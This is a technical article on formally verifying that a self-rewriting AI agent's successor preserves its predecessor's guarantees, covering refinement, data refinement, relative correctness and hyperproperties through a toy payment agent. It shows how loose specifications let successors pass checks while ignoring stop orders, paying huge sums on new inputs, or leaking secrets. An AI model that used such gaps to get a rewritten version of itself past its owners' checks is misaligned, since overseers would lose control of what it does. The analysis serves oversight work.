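The new routines for basic operations on elliptic curves had up to 38% higher throughput. The equivalence proofs average about 1,270 lines per pair, while the library's existing correctness proofs average about 850 lines per property. The routines differ too much in size for these averages to show which kind of proof takes less work, and Mazzucato and colleagues do not report how many hours the proofs took. They used HOL Light, a program that checks every step of a proof, so a reader has to trust only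 its small core and the mathematical model of the processor. Proofs on paper are more prone to error. Francez compared the factorial program with the one for powers of 2 and claimed that the factorial is larger for every x above 2. Naumann noticed that this is false for 3, where the factorial is 6 and the power of 2 is 8.

### What an AI system could promise

Suppose an agent rewrites the code around its language model and attaches a proof that the successor never pays more than the predecessor. The guarantee covers every request, including those nobody thought to test, and requires no specification of what the agent ought to pay. Others can check the proof without trusting the system that found it, and can combine the result with anything already proven about the predecessor. For example, on the 192 inputs where every payment by Old meets the specification, a successor that always finishes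 and never pays more must meet it too.

The rules offer little help with the language model itself, because it is not a short program of assignments and loops, but a proof can treat the model's answer as an open choice. If both versions send the same prompt to the same model at corresponding points, the second logic can consider only the runs in which the answers agree. The successor then promises that, whatever the model's answer, it pays no more than the predecessor could have paid after the same answer. If the successor sends a different prompt, this pairing is no longer justified, because the predecessor might never have received that answer.

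How much pairing helps depends on how much of the old program's structure the successor keeps. Suppose all the fees equal f, and the successor replaces the loop with a single multiplication, s := n × min(f, cap). No step of the new program corresponds to a pass of the old loop, so the proof has to describe the old total on its own, for example as i × f after i passes, and pairing saves no work. A similar difficulty arises with compilers. According to Naumann, some of their optimisations reorder an unlimited number of steps, and these have no obvious representation as a product of the kind he describes.

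Mazzucato and colleagues kept such problems manageable by working in stages. For their most heavily altered routine, Montgomery reduction, they proved each version equivalent to the one before and then linked the proofs. An agent that rewrote itself through many small edits could do the same if it kept the intermediate versions. An agent that wrote a new program from scratch would have no intermediate versions, so it would have to supply an exact description of what its predecessor computes, and there may be nobody who can write one for a program that grew through years of patches.

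## Refinement as a promise about the successor

The spending limit protects one property of Old, which the owner had to think of first. An owner who does not know which of Old's properties people rely on may prefer that New keep all of them. The computer scientist Ralph-Johan Back defined this idea in *On the notion of correct refinement of programs* (1980), where one program refines another if it satisfies every specification that the other satisfies. Back also found equivalence too restrictive in many cases, and looked for the weakest condition that would still preserve correctness.

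Back wanted to help people build programs by stepwise refinement, a method that Dijkstra and the Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth developed around 1970. The programmer starts with a specification and replaces it with more and more detailed versions until a machine can execute the result. Many of these steps are too complicated to check by eye, and Back's doctoral thesis, *On the correctness of refinement steps in program development* (1978), showed how to prove them correct. Carroll Morgan and others at Oxford developed a collection of laws for practical use, and Back and Joakim von Wright later wrote the standard textbook, *Refinement Calculus* (1998). In a self-rewrite, the predecessor takes the place of the specification.

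### Weakest preconditions

There are infinitely many specifications, so nobody can check them one at a time. Dijkstra's weakest preconditions turn the requirement into something we can calculate. The weakest precondition of c for Q, written wp(c, Q), is the set of all starting states from which c is certain to end in a state satisfying Q.

We find wp(c, Q) by working backwards through the program text. The rules below for single steps, sequences and conditionals appear in *Gradual Exact Logic* (2024), and Back (1980), in *Correctness Preserving Program Refinements*, also gives the rule for open choices:

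- wp(skip, Q) = Q
- wp(x := e, Q) = Q with e in place of x
- wp(c; d, Q) = wp(c, wp(d, Q))
- wp(if e then c else d, Q) = (e and wp(c, Q)) or (not e and wp(d, Q))
- wp(either c or d, Q) = wp(c, Q) and wp(d, Q)

For the program x := x + 1; y := 2 * x and the condition y = 8, the last assignment turns the condition into 2x = 8, and the first turns that into 2(x + 1) = 8, so the weakest precondition is x = 3. The rule for open choices contains "and" because the user cannot count on getting the better branch. When Old chooses between paying 0 and paying 50, the weakest precondition for p = 50 is "0 = 50 and 50 = 50", which is false.

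Loops need a longer formula. Back's condition for a loop is an endless list joined by "or": the loop ends in Q after no passes, or after at most one, or after at most two, and so on. The list has to be endless because there may be no single number of passes that is enough for all starting states, and Back used a logic that permits infinitely long formulas. Even then there is an awkward case, which he took from Dijkstra:

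```
while x ≠ 0 do
    if x ≥ 0 then x := x − 1
    else x := any number from 0 upwards
```

Every run from x = −1 ends, but the first pass can choose an arbitrarily large number, so no single limit on the number of passes holds for every run. No item in the list covers −1, so the calculation treats it as a state from which the loop might never end. If Old contained this loop, a successor that hangs at −1 would pass a proof based on the calculation. Back avoided the problem by restricting his method to a class of programs in which it does not arise.

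### The refinement order

New refines Old, written Old ⊑ New, if

wp(Old, Q) implies wp(New, Q), for every condition Q.

In other words, if Old is certain to achieve something from a given starting state, New is certain to achieve it too. An equivalent definition compares the results directly. Let the domain of a program be the set of starting states from which it is certain to end. Then New refines Old if

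- the domain of New includes the whole domain of Old, and
- from any state in Old's domain, New produces only results that Old could have produced.

Back proves that the two definitions agree by showing that each implies the other. If New meets the two conditions and Old is certain to end in Q from some state s, then New is also certain to end, and its results are among Old's, so they all satisfy Q. Conversely, if the implication holds for every Q, it holds when Q is exactly the set of results that Old can produce from any given state s in its domain. Old is certain to end in this set from s, so New is too, which is what the two conditions require. Requiring the implication "for every condition" is therefore strict, because one of the conditions is a complete list of what Old might do.

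Refinement is thus a relational postcondition plus a claim about termination. On Old's domain, every new run must end, and it must end in the same state as a matching old run. Of the five candidates tested earlier against the spending limit, only Copy and Steady refine Old.

Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988), in *On the Refinement Calculus*, give an example in which both the domain and the results change. Here "div" is division without the remainder:

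```
either  x := x div 2   (open if 2 divides x)
or      x := x div 3   (open if 3 divides x)
```

The replacement divides x by 2 if x is even, and by 3 otherwise. When x is 6, the old program may end with 3 or 2, while the replacement always ends with 3. When x is 7, neither of the old program's branches can run, so it fails, while the replacement ends with 2. The replacement is a refinement even though it behaves differently in both cases.

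Refinement is a preorder, meaning that every program refines itself and that if B refines A and C refines B, then C refines A. Both facts follow from the definition, since implications can be chained. *Whither Specifications as Programs* (Naumann and Ngo, 2019) gives a short example: "increase x by at least 2" ⊑ "add 3 or add 5" ⊑ "add 3". Two different programs can also refine each other, in which case they have the same domain and the same possible results on it but may behave differently outside it.

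Back also studied the version of refinement that preserves partial correctness. For deterministic programs, this order is exactly the reverse of total refinement, so it can only shrink the domain, whereas total refinement can only enlarge it. Loop would be an acceptable successor under partial refinement, so an agent's owner needs total refinement.

### Refining a part

A large system rarely changes all at once. If a program contains a part c, and c′ refines c, then replacing c with c′ refines the whole program. This holds because weakest preconditions are monotone, meaning that if Q implies T, then wp(c, Q) implies wp(c, T). A program that is certain to end in Q is also certain to end in any set that contains Q.

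Suppose d′ refines d in the program c; d. For any Q, wp(d, Q) implies wp(d′, Q). By monotonicity, wp(c, wp(d, Q)) implies wp(c, wp(d′, Q)), so c; d′ refines c; d. If we instead replace c with a refinement c′, then c′; d refines c; d directly by definition, with wp(d, Q) as the condition on the final state of c and c′. For conditionals, we treat each branch separately, and for a loop, we repeat the argument for each number of passes.

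Back illustrated the method with a program that computes x to the power y, where x is at least 1 and y is at least 0:

```
u := x; v := y; z := 1
while v ≠ 0 do
    decrease v so that z · u^v stays equal to x^y
```

The last line describes a step without saying how to perform it. One way is to multiply z by u and subtract 1 from v. Another is to do this only when v is odd, and to square u and halve v when v is even. Both refine the line, so either gives a correct program, and nobody has to reconsider the rest. With y = 100, the plain version needs 100 multiplications and the version with squaring needs 9. Refinement works best for improvements like this, which change only the effort and not the results.

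The argument assumes that the rest of the program depends only on what the replaced part computes. A self-rewriting program can easily break this assumption, because REWRITE reads the program's own text. If the agent refines its payment routine, the text changes, and REWRITE may then produce a different next version, about which the refinement guarantees nothing.

### Morgan's laws

Back's definition can be used to test a finished successor, but a successor produced by Morgan's laws needs no further test. The laws use a specification statement, written w : [pre, post], which means that if pre holds at the start, the program ends with post true and has changed no variables except those in w, called the frame. When the postcondition does not mention starting values, the statement's weakest precondition for Q is that pre holds and that post implies Q for all new values of w. Because it has a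 weakest precondition, a specification counts as a program, even if a computer cannot execute it. Saying that New satisfies the specification therefore means the same as saying that New refines it.

Four of the laws are enough for a small derivation:

- Contract the frame. w, x : [pre, post] ⊑ w : [pre, post].
- Weaken the precondition. If pre implies pre′, then w : [pre, post] ⊑ w : [pre′, post].
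- Strengthen the postcondition. If post′ implies post, then w : [pre, post] ⊑ w : [pre, post′].
- Introduce an assignment. If pre implies post with e in place of w, then w : [pre, post] ⊑ w := e.

Suppose that someone has written a careless specification for the payment agent. It covers only requests without a stop order, and its frame includes the stop flag, so the agent may change the flag. The laws lead from it to code:

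```
   p, stop : [stop is clear and 0 ≤ r ≤ 100,  0 ≤ p ≤ r]
⊑  (contract the frame)
   p : [stop is clear and 0 ≤ r ≤ 100,  0 ≤ p ≤ r]
⊑  (weaken the precondition)
   p : [0 ≤ r,  0 ≤ p ≤ r]
⊑  (strengthen the postcondition)
   p : [0 ≤ r,  0 ≤ p ≤ r and p ≤ 50]
⊑  (introduce an assignment)
   p := min(r, 50)
```

The last step is valid because, if r is not negative, the smaller of r and 50 lies between 0 and r and is at most 50. Since refinement is transitive, the assignment refines the original specification. The assignment also pays out when the stop flag is set, which is allowed because the original specification covered only requests with the flag clear.

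The law for postconditions allows specifications that no code can satisfy. If we had added p = 50 instead of p ≤ 50, a request for 10 would need a payment that is both 50 and at most 10. The extreme case is w : [true, false], which refines every program because it has no results that could be wrong. Programmers call such specifications miracles. Morgan's *Programming from Specifications* nevertheless doesn't require a check for them at each step, because a miracle can never turn into code, and a programmer who pursues one loses only time. A checker for self-rewrites gets the same protection if it accepts only executable programs as successors.

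### Changing how the program stores data

A successor that stores its data differently cannot end in the same state as its predecessor, even if nobody outside could notice a difference. Data refinement deals with this case, and it is the subject of half the papers in the collection by Morgan and colleagues. A proof of data refinement uses a coupling relation, which specifies which new memory states correspond to which old ones.

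Take the daily limit of 1,000 again, but suppose that Old keeps a list of the day's payments, called log, while New keeps only the amount still available, called left. Each version handles a proposed payment a in its own way:

```
Old:  if total(log) + a ≤ 1000
      then (append a to log; p := a)
      else p := 0

New:  if a ≤ left
      then (left := left − a; p := a)
      else p := 0
```

The coupling relation is left = 1000 − total(log). We have to show two things:

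- The starting memories correspond. In the morning log is empty and left is 1,000, so they do.
- Every operation preserves the correspondence. From corresponding memories and the same a, New must end wherever Old is certain to end, and each new run must have an old match with the same payment and a corresponding memory.

Here the two tests agree, because total(log) + a ≤ 1000 is the same condition as a ≤ 1000 − total(log). If both versions pay, the new total is total(log) + a, and 1000 minus that is left − a. If both refuse, neither memory changes. By induction, any series of proposed payments has the same outcome with New as with Old. The coupling relation also gives the conversion for a handover in the middle of the day.

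New can omit the individual payments because neither version has an operation that reveals them. Suppose that Old could also report the last payment. The payment lists (50, 50) and (50, 30, 20) both leave 900 available, but the last payment is 50 in the first list and 20 in the second. New has the same state after either list, so it could not always report the correct payment and would no longer refine Old. An agent that compresses its memory during a rewrite can therefore discard only details that none of its operations could ever reveal, and an auditor's right to inspect the records counts as an operation.

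### The payment agent under refinement

Old has an open choice on 50 of its 202 inputs, those where the request is above 50 and the stop flag is clear. On each of these, a refinement may always pay 0, always pay 50, or leave the choice open. On the other 152, it must pay exactly what Old pays.

Consider two candidates. Frugal is like Old, but always pays 0 on requests above 50 when the flag is clear. Repaired is like Old, but always pays 0 when the flag is set. The table gives the number of inputs in the weakest precondition of each program for four conditions:

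| Condition on the payment | Old | Frugal | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| p ≤ r | 202 | 202 | 202 |
| The agent's specification: p ≤ r, and p = 0 if stop is set | 192 | 192 | 202 |
| p = 0 | 92 | 142 | 102 |
| p = 50 | 11 | 11 | 1 |

Frugal refines Old. It loses no inputs in any row, or for any other condition one could write. Customers who request more than 50 now receive nothing, except on the ten large requests where the flag is set, for which Frugal still pays out 50. Old never guaranteed the customers who now receive nothing any other result.

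Repaired satisfies the agent's specification on all 202 inputs but does not refine Old, for the reason shown in the last row. Old was certain to pay 50 on eleven inputs. One was the unstopped request for exactly 50, and on the other ten someone had told it to stop. "Pays 50 on a stopped request for 95" is therefore a true guarantee about Old, although nobody wanted it. Refinement requires the successor to preserve every guarantee, useful or harmful.

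### Inputs outside the old domain

Suppose the owner wants an agent for requests of up to 500. Old was built only for requests up to 100, and we assume it can crash on larger ones. Since Old may not finish on these requests, none of them belongs to wp(Old, Q) for any Q, and the implication that defines refinement holds for them whatever New does. Old is therefore refined even by Wide, a candidate that behaves like Frugal up to 100 and pays out a million on every larger request, with or without a stop order.

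Morgan writes that if the starting state does not satisfy the precondition, "we do not know what will happen". In the extreme case, where the precondition is false, any program refines the specification, including endless loops and programs that change variables outside the frame. On requests above 100, Wide could therefore also clear the stop flag and still be a refinement.

This convention makes sense for someone building a program from a specification. The client agrees to use the program only where the precondition holds, and the programmer is free to choose what it does elsewhere. After a self-rewrite, clients may no longer stay within the old precondition. People kept large requests away from Old because it could not handle them, and they will start sending them to New because it can. An owner often replaces an AI system because the new version can do things the old one could not, and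 refinement of the old version gives no protection on the inputs that require those new abilities.

Giving Old a defined response to large requests does not help. If Old pays 0 on every request above 100 and ends normally, those requests belong to its domain, and every refinement must also pay 0 on them, so New could never acquire the ability to pay them. If Old instead crashes on those requests, refinement allows New to respond to them in any way.

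The owner can instead add an absolute specification for the new inputs and require New to refine it as well as Old:

p : [100 < r ≤ 500,  0 ≤ p ≤ r, and p = 0 if stop is set]

If Old may crash on requests above 100, the two requirements cannot conflict, because no input falls under both. Wide fails the added requirement. But somebody has to write this specification without using the predecessor as a model, since it has no behavior on these inputs to copy.

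### What carries over, and at what price

If {P} Old {Q} is true in the total sense and New refines Old, then {P} New {Q} is also true in that sense. Morgan and colleagues prove this by noting that P implies wp(Old, Q), which in turn implies wp(New, Q). Nobody has to repeat the earlier proofs for New, or even know which ones exist. Any fact of this kind that someone proves about Old after the handover also holds for New. Because refining a part refines the whole, guarantees about any larger program that contains Old and depends only on its results still hold when New replaces Old.

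The promise covers only what Old is certain to achieve. It does not cover results that were merely possible, such as paying 50 on a request for 60, or how often they occurred. Probabilistic versions of refinement address frequency. Naumann and Ngo recall that removing possible results can destroy confidentiality guarantees that depend on the whole set of them.

Back proved that, for deterministic programs, New must give exactly the same result as Old wherever Old ended. A refinement may be faster, use less memory, or repair an endless loop or a crash, but it can never correct a wrong answer. It has slightly more freedom when Old allows several results, because it may remove some of them. If Old could pay either 50 or 70 on a request for 60, a refinement could drop the 70. On the ten stopped requests, however, Old can make only one payment, which is wrong, so every refinement must make the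 same payment.

For an agent built around a language model, how much refinement restricts New depends on how the proof describes the model. If the proof treats the model as a fixed function from prompts to answers, New must give the same answer as Old to practically every prompt, even when the owner wants a better one. If the proof instead assumes that the model may return any text, New may answer anything, so refinement constrains only the code around the model and doesn't ensure that the answers improve.

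A weaker promise would preserve fewer specifications. Back noted that if only some specifications matter, the resulting relation is usually weaker than full refinement. In *Programming Without Refinement*, Benabdelali, Jilani and colleagues (2018) state that New refines Old exactly if New is at least as correct as Old with respect to every specification. To repair the stop-flag defect, the owner has to drop at least the specifications that require a payment of 50 on stopped requests, and so has to decide which ones to keep.

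## Relative correctness, or being no worse by a given specification

An owner who cares about only one specification can require much less than refinement. The successor must satisfy that specification wherever the predecessor did. This is relative correctness. Jaoua, Frias and Mili (2014) arrived at it in *On Faults and Faulty Programs* while trying to define a fault. Programmers can often fix the same failure in any of several places, so it is unclear where the fault was or whether there was only one. Removing a fault may not make the program correct, because others may remain, but it should make the program better, so defining a fault required defining "better".

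Let P be the predecessor and P′ the successor, both deterministic for now. We treat a program as the set of pairs (input, result) that it produces, and a specification R as the set of pairs that it allows. The competence domain of P is the set of inputs on which P ends with a result that R allows, written dom(R ∩ P). Then P′ is more correct than P by R if

dom(R ∩ P) ⊆ dom(R ∩ P′).

By convention, "more correct" includes "equally correct". P′ is strictly more correct than P if it also succeeds on some input where P fails. A fault is then any part of a program whose replacement could make the program strictly more correct.

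Relative correctness can also be written as a relational postcondition: if P and P′ start from equal inputs and P's result satisfies R, then the result of P′ also satisfies R. Termination requires a separate claim, that P′ finishes on every input where P succeeds.

### Ten programs for one specification

Benabdelali and colleagues illustrate the order with a specification for a single non-negative whole number s. The final value of s must lie between the square and the cube of its starting value. The table shows what ten programs do with the four smallest inputs.

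| Program | From 0 | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | Competence domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Allowed results* | *0* | *1* | *4 to 8* | *9 to 27* | |
| abort (never succeeds) | – | – | – | – | empty |
| s := 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | {0} |
| s := 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | {1} |
| s := 2s³ − 8 | −8 | −6 | 8 | 46 | {2} |
| skip | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | {0, 1} |
| s := 2s³ − 3s² + 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 29 | {1, 2} |
| s := s⁴ − 5s | 0 | −4 | 6 | 66 | {0, 2} |
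| s := s² | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | all inputs |
| s := s³ | 0 | 1 | 8 | 27 | all inputs |
| s := (s² + s³)/2 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 18 | all inputs |

Absolute correctness sorts these into three correct programs and seven incorrect ones. Relative correctness also ranks many of the incorrect ones against each other. For example, skip is strictly more correct than s := 0. But 2s³ − 3s² + 2 and s⁴ − 5s are incomparable. Each succeeds on two inputs, including one where the other fails, so neither could replace the other under this rule, but s² could replace either.

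A successor need not copy the predecessor's correct answers. Starting from s = 2, the program 2s³ − 3s² + 2 ends with 6 and the program s³ ends with 8, and the specification allows both. *Toward a theory of program repair* (Khaireddine, Zakharchenko and colleagues, 2023) points out that regression tests reject some improvements because they check that old correct behaviour stays the same.

This freedom can cause trouble when the program is part of a larger one. If the next component crashes on any number above 7, replacing 2s³ − 3s² + 2 with s³ breaks a run that used to work. Making a part more correct by its own specification may therefore leave the whole less correct, whereas refining a part always refines the whole.

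### Improving a program in steps

In *Program Derivation by Correctness Enhancements* (2016), Diallo, Ghardallou and colleagues build a program by starting from abort and making it more and more correct. Their example is Fermat decomposition, which takes n and finds whole numbers x and y with n = x² − y² and 0 ≤ y ≤ x. Here x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y), and the two factors differ by 2y, so they are both even or both odd. A solution exists exactly when n is odd or a multiple of 4, and the specification covers only those inputs.

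The original programs find square roots by repeated addition. With ⌈ ⌉ for rounding up, they amount to this:

```
Squares:  x := ⌈√n⌉;  y := 0

Near:     x := ⌈√n⌉;  y := ⌈√(x² − n)⌉

Search:   x := ⌈√n⌉
          while x² − n is not a perfect square do x := x + 1
          y := √(x² − n)
```

Squares succeeds only when n is a perfect square. For n = 91 it wrongly gives x = 10 and y = 0. Near gives x = 10 and y = 3, which is right because 100 − 9 = 91. Near also succeeds when n is a perfect square, because x² − n is then 0. Near fails for n = 33, where x = 6 leaves a difference of 3. Search moves on to x = 7, finds the difference 16, and returns y = 4. Search tries every possible x in turn, so it succeeds whenever a solution exists.

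Of the numbers from 1 to 10,000, 7,500 have a solution. Squares solves 100 of them, Near 989 and Search all of them. (Diallo and colleagues count 996 for Near, but their formula counts six squares twice and includes 0.)

Search is not a refinement of Near, because when n = 6, which has no solution, Near returns a useless answer while Search runs forever. The specification does not cover 6, so this difference does not affect relative correctness, but it would matter to anyone who submitted a 6. An owner who wants the successor to reject such inputs has to say so in the specification.

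Benabdelali and colleagues derived further programs in this way, including one that breaks text into lines. They conclude that the method is practical only if a small gain in correctness requires only a small change to the program's source, which isn't always the case. Much of the new code also needs fresh verification at every step, whereas refinement settles each design decision once.

### More correct means more reliable

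The reliability of a program P with respect to R is the probability that it succeeds on a random input. If input s occurs with probability θ(s), the reliability of P is the sum of θ(s) over its competence domain.

**Theorem.** If P′ is more correct than P by R, then P′ is at least as reliable as P by R under every distribution of inputs.

Every input in the sum for P is also in the sum for P′. The second sum may include more inputs, but no probability is negative, so the second sum cannot be smaller than the first.

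The converse also holds. If P′ fails on some input where P succeeds, then P has reliability 1 and P′ has reliability 0 under the distribution where only that input occurs. P′ is therefore more correct than P exactly when it is at least as reliable under every distribution.

Jaoua and colleagues stress that a program can be more reliable without being more correct, so comparing reliability under one input distribution is not enough to establish relative correctness. For example, the reliability of 2s³ − 3s² + 2 minus that of s⁴ − 5s is θ(1) − θ(0), where θ(s) is the probability of input s. The first program is more reliable when ones are more common than zeros, but if users start sending more zeros than ones, the second becomes more reliable.

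The size of an improvement also depends on the inputs. If all solvable n up to 10,000 are equally likely, Squares succeeds about 1% of the time and Near about 13%. When Benabdelali and colleagues tested both on 4,000 random inputs, Squares succeeded 25% of the time and Near 34%. The order stayed the same, as the theorem guarantees. This guarantee is useful in a self-rewrite because nobody has to predict what people will ask of the successor, whereas a higher average score on one set of inputs might not carry over to another.

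Reliability depends on how often a program fails, not on how much damage each failure does. A successor that fails on exactly the same inputs as its predecessor, but does far more damage each time, is equally correct and equally reliable.

### Repairing programs one fault at a time

Khaireddine and colleagues argue that automatic repair tools often test for the wrong thing. Many accept a patch only if the patched program passes every test. If a program has several faults, a patch that removes one still leaves some tests failing, so these tools discard it.

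They modified one such tool, jGenProg, to keep any patch that makes the program strictly more correct on the test inputs, meaning that the new version passes every test the old one passed and at least one more. The researchers then planted three faults in a mathematics library with about 3,600 tests. The modified tool removed them one at a time in about 14 minutes. The original jGenProg ran for nine hours without success, although it had generated and discarded one of the useful patches. The experiments used only a few combinations of planted faults, so they are weak evidence of how often the change would help with naturally occurring bugs.

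Improvement in steps can also get stuck. Suppose a program should add up a[1] to a[N], but starts at a[0] and stops at a[N − 1]. Two edits would fix it:

| Version | Correct when |
|---|---|
| Original | a[0] = a[N] |
| Start corrected | a[N] = 0 |
| End corrected | a[0] = 0 |
| Both corrected | always |

None of the first three conditions implies another, so neither edit is an improvement on its own. An agent that had only these two edits, and required each one to improve the program, would never fix the sum. It has to make both edits in one rewrite or find a different one, such as adding a[i + 1] on each pass. In one experiment, the modified tool tried 462 single changes without finding an improvement. It then tried pairs of changes and found a repair after about 46 minutes in total.

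Tests establish relative correctness only for the inputs tested. In another experiment, an unmodified tool called Cardumen produced a patch for a search routine that passed all seven tests but was still wrong. Khaireddine and colleagues know of no general method for proving that one program is more correct than another.

### Programs with open choices

The payment agent Old has open choices, so it needs a more general definition, which Desharnais, Diallo and colleagues, in *Relational mathematics for relative correctness*, provide. For programs that always finish, P′ is more correct than P by R if

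- P′ could satisfy R on every input where P could, and
- on those inputs, P′ makes no error that P could not have made.

In symbols, dom(R ∩ P) ⊆ dom(R ∩ P′) as before, and every pair in P′ whose input is in dom(R ∩ P) is also in R or P.

Without the condition on errors, a successor would only need to be able to succeed, which is easy. Anything, a successor that may pay any amount on any request, could satisfy every specification that some payment satisfies, so it would be fully correct by all of them. It fails the condition because it can make errors that Old could not. On an unstopped request for 40, for example, Old always pays 40, but Anything might wrongly pay 90.

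The two conditions also preserve certainty. If P is certain to satisfy R on some input, it makes no errors there, so P′ cannot make any either and is also certain to satisfy R. If P may be right or wrong, P′ may keep the same errors. In an example by Diallo and colleagues, the specification allows the results 1, 2 and 3 for one input. P ends with 0 or 1, and P′ ends with 0 or 3. P′ is acceptable on this input because P could also have ended with 0. A program that ends with 1 or 7 would not be acceptable, because 7 is an error that P could not make.

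Leaving choices open is useful even when describing deterministic programs, because the description can omit details. *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili, 2016) compares two programs by a specification that requires the final value of x to be at least three times the square of its starting value, which is at least 1. The first program multiplies x by 13, the second multiplies it by 19, and both also change y. Since the specification does not mention y, we can leave its final value open. The first program meets the specification for starting values of x up to 4 and the second for values up to 6, so the second is more correct.

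Relative correctness is a weak promise if the proof assumes nothing about what a language model will answer. Where Old might be right or wrong, New only has to be capable of succeeding and avoid new kinds of error, so it may succeed much less often than Old.

### The link to refinement

**Theorem.** For deterministic programs, P′ refines P exactly when P′ is more correct than P by every specification.

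Suppose first that P′ refines P. Then P′ gives the same result as P on every input where P ends, so whenever P's result satisfies a specification, the result of P′ does too. P′ is therefore more correct than P by every specification.

Suppose P′ is more correct than P by every specification. One of these specifications is P's own behaviour, which allows exactly the results that P produces. P satisfies it on every input where P ends, so P′ must satisfy it on those inputs too, which it can do only by giving the same results. P′ therefore refines P.

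The theorem's equivalence can fail for programs with open choices. Frugal, the version that always pays 0 on unstopped requests above 50, refines Old. But if a specification requires a payment of exactly 50 on an unstopped request for 60, Old could satisfy it and Frugal cannot, so Frugal is not more correct by that specification under the definition for such programs. The equivalence holds again if we count only inputs on which a program is certain to succeed, because "at least as correct by every specification" then means the same as Back's definition of refinement. For Old and the agent's own specification R, both ways of counting give 192 inputs, since on each input either all of Old's possible payments satisfy R or none does.

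If a deterministic successor improves on its predecessor by one specification without refining it, it is worse by some other specification. A claim that such a rewrite is an improvement must therefore name the specification.

A specification also determines how much of the old behaviour the successor has to respect. Benabdelali and colleagues call this part of the behaviour the projection of P on R:

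Π_R(P) = all pairs in R or P whose input is in dom(R ∩ P).

For a deterministic program P, the projection Π_R(P) is R restricted to the competence domain. P′ is more correct than P by R exactly when Π_R(P′) refines Π_R(P). The two conditions for refinement, applied to the projections, become the condition on where P′ could succeed and the condition on errors.

For example, let x and y be whole numbers, possibly negative, and let R require that x end up as the sum of their starting values. One program that attempts this is

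```
while y ≠ 0 do (x := x + 1; y := y − 1)
```

The program succeeds when y starts at 0 or above and runs forever otherwise. It also sets y to 0, which R does not require. The projection keeps the correct sum for y ≥ 0 but allows any final value of y. The assignment x := x + y is strictly more correct because it also handles negative y, but it is not a refinement because it leaves y unchanged. If another component relied on y being 0 afterwards, switching to the assignment would break that component.

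### The payment agent by its own specification

The agent's specification R requires p ≤ r, and p = 0 if stop is set. Here is how six possible successors compare with Old, which satisfies R on 192 of the 202 inputs:

| Successor | Inputs where R holds | Compared with Old by R | Refines Old? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frugal: like Old, but always pays 0 on unstopped requests above 50 | 192 | equally correct | yes |
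| Million: like Old, but pays a million on the ten stopped requests where Old pays 50 | 192 | equally correct | no |
| Half: like Old, but pays 0 on stopped requests from 91 to 95 | 197 | strictly more correct | no |
| Swap: like Repaired, but pays 51 on the unstopped request for 50 | 201 | incomparable | no |
| Repaired: like Old, but always pays 0 when stop is set | 202 | strictly more correct | no |
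| Zero: always pays 0 | 202 | strictly more correct | no |

Relative correctness accepts Repaired, which refinement rejects, and Half, which a rule requiring full correctness would reject. It rejects Swap because Swap fails on one input where Old succeeded, even though Swap satisfies R on nine more inputs than Old does.

Zero is fully correct by R, which never requires a payment, so once Zero is in service, no later successor would have to pay anyone either. Million is acceptable because Old already fails on the ten stopped requests, and relative correctness does not limit what a successor does where its predecessor fails.

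The owner can exclude Zero by strengthening R to require p = r on unstopped requests up to 50. Old still satisfies the stronger specification on 192 inputs and Repaired on all 202. Zero now fails on the 50 requests from 1 to 50, so it satisfies the specification on only 152 inputs and becomes incomparable with Old. Million is still equally correct, but the earlier spending limit excludes it by requiring each new run to have an old match that paid at least as much.

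Half, Repaired and Frugal remain acceptable under both requirements. If the owner objects to how Frugal treats requests above 50, the specification also needs a minimum payment for those requests. Old guarantees no minimum there, so the owner would have to choose the amount.

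## Hyperproperties and promises about sets of runs

Suppose a shop sees what the payment agent pays but must not learn how much the customer requested. On an unstopped request above 50, Old pays either 0 or 50. Both payments are possible for each of the 50 requests in that range, so the shop cannot tell from the payment which one was made. A successor called Parity pays 50 on these requests if r is odd and 0 if r is even, and otherwise behaves like Old. Every payment by Parity is one that Old could have made, so Parity refines Old. It is also equally correct by the agent's specification. But a shop that knows the request was above 50 can now tell from the payment whether it was odd or even.

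No run of Parity is wrong on its own. Paying 50 on a request for 51 was harmless under Old because Old could also have paid 50 on a request for 52. Secrecy depends on which other runs are possible, so we need a way to state requirements on a whole set of runs.

### Trace properties and hyperproperties

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) treats a run as an infinite sequence of states, called a trace. If the program stops, the trace repeats its last state forever. Let T be the set of all runs of a system.

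- A trace property is a set P of runs. The system satisfies it if T ⊆ P, meaning that every run is in P.
- A hyperproperty is a set H of sets of runs. The system satisfies it if T ∈ H, meaning that H allows exactly this set of runs.

"The system never writes to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, because we can check each run separately. So is the requirement that p ≤ r. We can turn any trace property P into a hyperproperty by allowing all subsets of P, but some hyperproperties do not arise in this way. One example is a one-second limit on the mean response time over all runs, which allows a slow run if there are enough fast ones. The same limit on the mean within each run is a trace property.

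The best-known hyperproperties concern secrets. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference, which requires that commands from high-clearance users not affect what low-clearance users observe. For a program that takes its inputs at the start and always finishes, we can use a simpler version. Let sec(t) be the secret input of a run t, pub(t) its public input, and out(t) what the observer sees.

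- Noninterference: for all t and u in T, if pub(t) = pub(u), then out(t) = out(u).
- Generalised noninterference: for all t and u in T, there is a w in T with sec(w) = sec(t), pub(w) = pub(u) and out(w) = out(u).

Noninterference requires that the public input alone determine what the observer sees. Generalised noninterference, which Daryl McCullough proposed for nondeterministic systems, requires only that whatever the observer sees could also have occurred with any other secret input.

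For the payment agent, r is the secret, the stop flag is the public input and p is what the shop observes. On unstopped requests above 50, Old and three of its refinements compare as follows:

| Program | Payment | Noninterference | Generalised noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0 or 50 | fails | holds |
| Steady | always 50 | holds | holds |
| Frugal | always 0 | holds | holds |
| Parity | 50 if r is odd, 0 if r is even | fails | fails |

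Old fails the strict version because two runs with the same flag can end in different payments. Parity fails both versions. It has a run that pays 50 on a request for 51 and a run that pays 0 on a request for 52. The generalised version therefore requires a run that pays 0 on a request for 51, which Parity doesn't have.

Generalised noninterference constrains only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. If Old paid 50 on 99 of every 100 odd requests and on hardly any even ones, it would still satisfy it, although the shop could guess the parity almost every time.

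### How many runs it takes to show a violation

A safety property is a trace property whose violations we can detect in finite time and cannot undo. For example, if a policy forbids writing to the network after reading a file, a run that does so has violated the policy regardless of what happens next. Clarkson and Schneider extend this idea to sets of runs. A hyperproperty is k-safety if every violation shows up in the beginnings of at most k runs, and no more steps or runs can repair it.

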